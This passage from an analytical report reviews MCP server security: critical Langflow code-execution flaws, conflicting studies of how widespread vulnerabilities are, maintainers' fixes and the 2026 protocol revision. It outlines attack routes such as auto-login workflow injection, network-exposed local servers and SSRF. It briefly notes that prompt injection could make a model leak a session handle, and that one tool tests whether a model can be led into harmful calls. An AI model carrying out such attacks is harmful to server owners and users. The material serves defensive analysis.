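The last two are the critical flaws that IBM announced on 28 October 2026, both scored 9.8. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) quotes IBM's description of one as remote code execution "exploitable through model context protocol tool enumeration", which means listing the available tools. The flaws affect Langflow versions 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. Version 1.13.0 fixes them and turns automatic login off by default.

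This is weaker support for OX than it first appears, because IBM has not blamed the launching of local servers. Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, reconstructs the attack differently. The attacker obtains an administrator session through automatic login, finds Langflow's tools for editing workflows, and adds a component containing Python code, which Langflow then runs as it would any other component. If Trent is right, the attack would work even without MCP's stdio transport, and the main failure was the missing login.

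Another IBM notice, *MCP Server Configuration Validator Bypass via File Upload API*, describes a different Langflow flaw, in which listing the MCP servers could itself start processes from a malicious configuration. The October flaw might work similarly, but IBM classifies it as a code generation problem, which fits Trent's account better.

IBM's *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features*, published on 31 July, covers the unchecked launch command and a flaw caused by an incomplete list of forbidden inputs. OSV's *CVE-2026-12940* (2026) describes a similar gap in the filter on Langflow's launcher, which let attackers run code without an account. Langflow also checked server configurations that arrived through one route but not those that users uploaded as files. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-81941* describes a launch that bypassed controls meant to prevent it,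 in versions up to 1.11.5.

These repeated failures support OX's view that leaving the problem to each application works badly, but they give less support to its proposed remedy, because a filter inside the official SDKs could have similar gaps. IBM also treated the flaws as Langflow's own and fixed them there, as Anthropic's position would require. Turning off automatic login may have been the most effective single change, because it removes the easiest way for a stranger to reach the launcher.

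It is not clear whether anyone has used the October flaws in an attack. On 30 October, neither was in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, although six other Langflow flaws were. Cornelißen (2026, *Langflow*) also knew of no attacks as of early November. A public program for security testers can already use the login flaw to list a Langflow server's tools without a password, but it does not run code. Cornelißen advises anyone who left Langflow open to the internet to assume that attackers have its stored access keys and to replace them.

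## How common the flaws are: Equixly, Backslash and later counts

The individual flaws in Inspector, mcp-remote and Langflow don't show how many MCP servers are vulnerable. Equixly and Backslash tried to measure that in the first half of 2025. Equixly's best-known figure, command injection in 43% of the servers it tested, is probably far too high for MCP servers in general. In later studies, the share of servers with a flaw ranges from under 1% to 43%, mostly because the studies examined different servers and counted different things.

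### What Equixly's percentages measure

Equixly tested some of the most popular servers over about a month. It reported command injection in 43% of them, SSRF in 30%, path traversal in 22% and other problems in 5%. Its code example came from a popular server that inserted notification details into a command without checking them.

The four figures appear under the heading "Vulnerability Distribution" and add up to exactly 100%. Shares of servers would not normally do that, because servers with two kinds of flaw raise the total and servers with none lower it. Unless the total is a coincidence, each server would have to be counted under exactly one kind of flaw. Equixly could have done this by leaving out the servers where it found nothing and listing each of the others under its worst flaw, but then the 43% would apply only to servers already known to be vulnerable.

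Shares of flaws, on the other hand, always add up to 100%, apart from rounding. For example, 16 command injections, 11 SSRFs, 8 path traversals and 2 other flaws would produce Equixly's percentages. If those 37 flaws came from 200 servers, at most 8% of the servers would have command injection, but if they came from 40 servers, up to 40% could have it. Equixly didn't publish the number of servers, so nobody else can convert its shares of flaws into shares of servers.

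Equixly's wording ("43% of tested implementations") suggests that its percentages are shares of servers, but the heading and the arithmetic suggest that they are shares of flaws. Later data also fit the second reading. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 53 flaws in MCP servers from the US National Vulnerability Database and from reports on GitHub. Command injection accounted for 27 of them (51%), so 43% would be unremarkable as a share of flaws. The match is loose, since SSRF made up only 6% of their collection, compared with Equixly's 30%. Their collection also contains only flaws that somebody looked for and reported.

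Read as a share of servers, Equixly's 43% is hard to reconcile with later findings. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry and found possible command injection in 1.06%. Kraishan then checked 42 of these alerts by hand, judged only 7 to be real, and lowered the estimate to 0.18%. That is a lower bound, because the scanner read at most 40 files per repository and could miss flaws in the files it did read. But Equixly's figure is about forty times even the uncorrected 1.06%. Equixly's choice of popular servers probably doesn't explain the gap, because Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's popularity on GitHub and its number of findings.

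### NeighborJack and the scan of local servers

Backslash scanned thousands of publicly available servers that people run on their own machines. Naamnih and Ginzburg analysed the code and did not contact running servers. The most common problem, which they named "NeighborJack", was a server set to accept connections on every network interface (the address 0.0.0.0) instead of only from its own machine. They found hundreds of cases.

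If a developer starts such a server in a café, someone on the same Wi-Fi network can connect to it and call its tools, provided that the network lets devices reach each other and no firewall blocks the connection. A weather tool would only give the stranger a forecast, but a tool that runs commands could let them take control of the laptop. Naamnih and Ginzburg found dozens of servers that allowed arbitrary commands, several of which also accepted connections from the whole network.

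Their example of the command problem is a function that runs the command it is given. Sun and colleagues would not count this as a flaw if a server openly offers the function as a tool, though exposing it to other people on a café's network would still be dangerous.

Some news reports made the findings sound much worse. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of MCP Servers at Risk of RCE and Data Leaks* said the scan covered more than 7,000 servers "currently accessible on the public Web". In fact the servers' code was public, and NeighborJack exposes a running server to its local network. ITPro's *MCP servers used by developers and 'vibe coders' are riddled with vulnerabilities* reported that around half of more than 15,000 servers were dangerously misconfigured or carelessly built. Backslash had written that it scanned about half of the available servers, and ITPro seems to have mistaken this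 for the proportion with flaws.

The correct rates are much lower. Infosecurity Magazine reported around 70 servers with severe flaws, which is 1% of 7,000. "Hundreds" of NeighborJack cases would be between 3% and 13%. Kraishan's corrected estimate for exposed servers, 6.8%, falls within that range, although it also includes servers that disable authentication or accept requests from any website.

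The current MCP specification addresses NeighborJack only by recommending that local servers accept connections solely from their own machine (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It also requires servers to reject requests with an invalid Origin header, which identifies the website a request came from. This check stops malicious web pages like those that could attack Inspector, but an attacker on the same network can use a program that sends no Origin header.

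### Servers open to the internet

Counting the servers that strangers can reach over the internet requires contacting running ones. In 2025 Bitsight, a company that assesses cyber risk, sent ordinary connection requests and found roughly 1,000 servers that accepted them without authorisation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025). Some of these servers offered tools for running commands inside a company's cloud systems, opening customer records or sending WhatsApp messages in bulk.

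In July 2026, Padilla tested the tools as well. Of 640 servers confirmed to be running MCP, Padilla audited 414 and found 68 flaws worth reporting. One document-search server put the caller's search text straight into a database query, so a caller could rewrite the query.

Padilla found that 91.8% of the audited servers did not use OAuth. Padilla's discussion calls these servers "unauthenticated", but many of them used fixed tokens or keys instead, though some of the tokens were empty or easy to guess. In the only scan that recorded whether callers could use tools without any credential, 106 of 464 servers (23%) allowed it.

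Both percentages are probably too high for internet-facing servers as a whole. Padilla excluded servers that returned an authentication error to the first request, which is how a server with a working login would respond. Some owners also leave a server open on purpose, for example because it searches public documentation and doesn't need a login. Padilla didn't count such servers separately.

Padilla reports 687 tools that appeared to let users run commands without a login, which is harder to justify. Padilla identified them from their names and descriptions and sent only harmless test commands, so some may do less than described.

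Many of these servers do not last long. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later, which suggests that many of them were experiments. The total number of exposed servers, whether flawed or not, is also uncertain. Kale cites a late-April count by Censys, a search engine for internet-connected machines, of 12,520 exposed MCP services. Padilla's own Censys search on 1 May returned about 21,000, probably because the search terms differed.

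### Why the rates run from under 1% to 43%

*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) reported the highest rate among the later studies. Its program, also called ToFu, reads a tool's description to work out what the tool should refuse, then sends it hostile inputs and checks whether it refuses them. The table compares this result with three others, including the figure from Hasan and colleagues as Kraishan cites it.

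| Study | What it examined | Result | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 open-source servers | 7.2% of servers | General vulnerabilities found by automated code analysis |
| Kraishan | 14,353 servers in the public registry | About 7.6% of servers | Serious weaknesses matched by code patterns, corrected for false alarms |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 code repositories | 106 flaws, so at most 0.27% of repositories | New flaws that an attacker could exploit through a model |
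| Ananto and colleagues | 273 servers that ran successfully | 118 servers, or 43% | Unsafe handling of hostile input, confirmed by hand |

Ananto and colleagues also ran VIPER-MCP, the tool built by Sun and colleagues, on their own 273 servers. Their results roughly show how much of the gap between 0.27% and 43% comes from the choice of servers and how much from the definition of a flaw. VIPER-MCP confirmed exploits in 11 servers, or 4%, about fifteen times its rate in the original study. ToFu found bugs in about eleven times as many of the same servers as VIPER-MCP did. However, four of the 11 exploits used tools that are meant to run code, which Sun and colleagues exclude, so the choice of servers probably matters somewhat less than these figures suggest and the definition of a flaw somewhat more.

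The ToFu study used an atypical set of servers. Ananto and colleagues started with projects that had at least ten stars on GitHub and kept those they could install and run. They then required at least one tool to return a successful result for a hostile input. This removed servers that couldn't work without an outside account, but it would also remove a server that correctly rejected every hostile input. As a share of all 417 servers on which ToFu ran a tool, the rate is 28%.

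ToFu also counted more kinds of flaw than VIPER-MCP. Of its 253 confirmed bugs, 115 were cases of a tool returning hostile text without making it safe to display, and 58 let a caller insert false entries in a log. Both kinds are usually less serious than flaws that let an attacker run commands on the machine. The three kinds that VIPER-MCP looks for made up only 74 of ToFu's bugs.

VIPER-MCP and ToFu also confirm flaws differently. VIPER-MCP has to get a model to make the harmful call, whereas ToFu sends hostile values directly to the MCP tool. On one server, VIPER-MCP's code analysis flagged the same SSRF flaw that ToFu found, but VIPER-MCP didn't confirm it because its model tried only a harmless public address. Direct testing is a better guide to whether the code is safe, but VIPER-MCP's test is closer to what an attacker could do to a local server that only its host can reach.

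ToFu's 43% does not confirm Equixly's 43%, because it counts servers with any kind of bug. Only three of the bugs were command injection, so at most about 1% of the servers had that flaw. Similar totals can hide disagreement even when the servers are the same. When Ananto and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 review the 273 servers, it flagged 119, but only 71 of those were among the 118 that ToFu flagged. Kraishan's 7.6% may also be close to Hasan and colleagues' 7.2% only by chance. Most of Kraishan's figure comes from servers exposed to a network, and Kraishan warns that differences between published rates may reflect the accuracy of the scanners as much as the servers.

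### How maintainers responded

Only 30% of the teams that Equixly notified fixed the problem, and the rest dismissed it or never replied. Shi and colleagues got a much better response to the 53 flaws they reported. Maintainers fixed 33 of them (62.3%) as a high priority and 8 as a low priority, replied about 9 without fixing them, and ignored 3.

Timing may explain part of the difference. Equixly published after about a month of testing, while the repairs that Shi and colleagues studied took 37.3 days on average, so some teams that Equixly counted as silent may have acted later. The way Shi and colleagues selected flaws probably matters more. They drew on public databases and project pages, where a flaw that a developer dismissed in a private email is less likely to appear, so their figures may be too favourable. Equixly's figures cover an unknown number of teams at an early date.

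Of the 41 fixes that Shi and colleagues examined, 4 left the flaw exploitable. They describe a server called Markdownify, which converts web pages to plain formatted text and which attackers could make fetch internal addresses. Its maintainer blocked private addresses, but a user pointed out that the check was minimal and could be bypassed. Fixes changed about 204 lines of code on average. The unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when the study ended.

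Large organisations make the same mistakes. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin found SSRF flaws in servers from Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. The flaw in Google's server, which connects models to databases, scored 8.0 for severity, and the fix added lists of allowed and blocked addresses. JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched content. One checked the address against an approved list, but according to Mohiuddin the other fetched any address it received.

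Mohiuddin had predicted in May 2026 that teams with no shared code would keep producing SSRF flaws, and he regards the five cases as confirmation. The cases show that the flaw isn't confined to hobbyists. But SSRF is an old risk in any program that fetches addresses for its users, and five cases found by someone looking for them can't show how common it is in MCP servers. All five organisations fixed the flaw, though Mohiuddin says five US federal MCP servers still have unresolved findings.

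### Equixly's criticisms of the protocol, and the 2026 revision

Equixly also blamed the protocol itself, objecting that MCP put session identifiers in web addresses, gave little guidance on authentication and did not require messages to be signed. The specification of 28 July 2026 removes the cause of the complaint about session identifiers and partly addresses the one about authentication, but it still does not require signed messages.

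A server uses a session identifier to recognize which requests belong to the same conversation. If the identifier is part of a web address, it can end up in logs, and anyone who reads them may be able to take over the session. The original HTTP transport had this problem. MCP deprecated that transport in the protocol version dated 26 March 2025, three days before Equixly's post. Its replacement, Streamable HTTP, carried the identifier in a request header instead. According to MCP's changelog, the July 2026 revision removes both the header and protocol-level sessions.

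The old transport remains available because deprecated features stay in the specification for at least twelve months. Kraishan found 308 servers that still declared it, and 44% of them had a serious finding, compared with 12% of those using Streamable HTTP. Kraishan explains the difference by saying that the old transport is a sign of older, less maintained code.

Removing sessions also moves some of the risk elsewhere. The internet security company Akamai lists the hijacking of protocol sessions among the risks that the revision reduces or removes. But a server that needs to remember something between calls now issues a handle, a piece of text that the model passes back as an ordinary tool input. Kale warns that an attacker could use prompt injection to obtain a handle and then use it as a credential. That should work only if the server accepts the handle without checking who sent it.

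The guidance on authentication is now detailed, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still calls authorisation "OPTIONAL", as it did in June 2025. Servers that support authorisation must accept only access tokens issued for them, and clients must not put tokens in web addresses. Under rules added in the July revision, clients must also check which login service a response came from, if the response names one, and must not reuse one service's credentials with another. These rules make logins safer, but they don't protect a server whose owner never sets one up.

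The official list of changes does not include message signing. Signing would help most on connections without HTTPS, such as those a local attacker could use to exploit mcp-remote.
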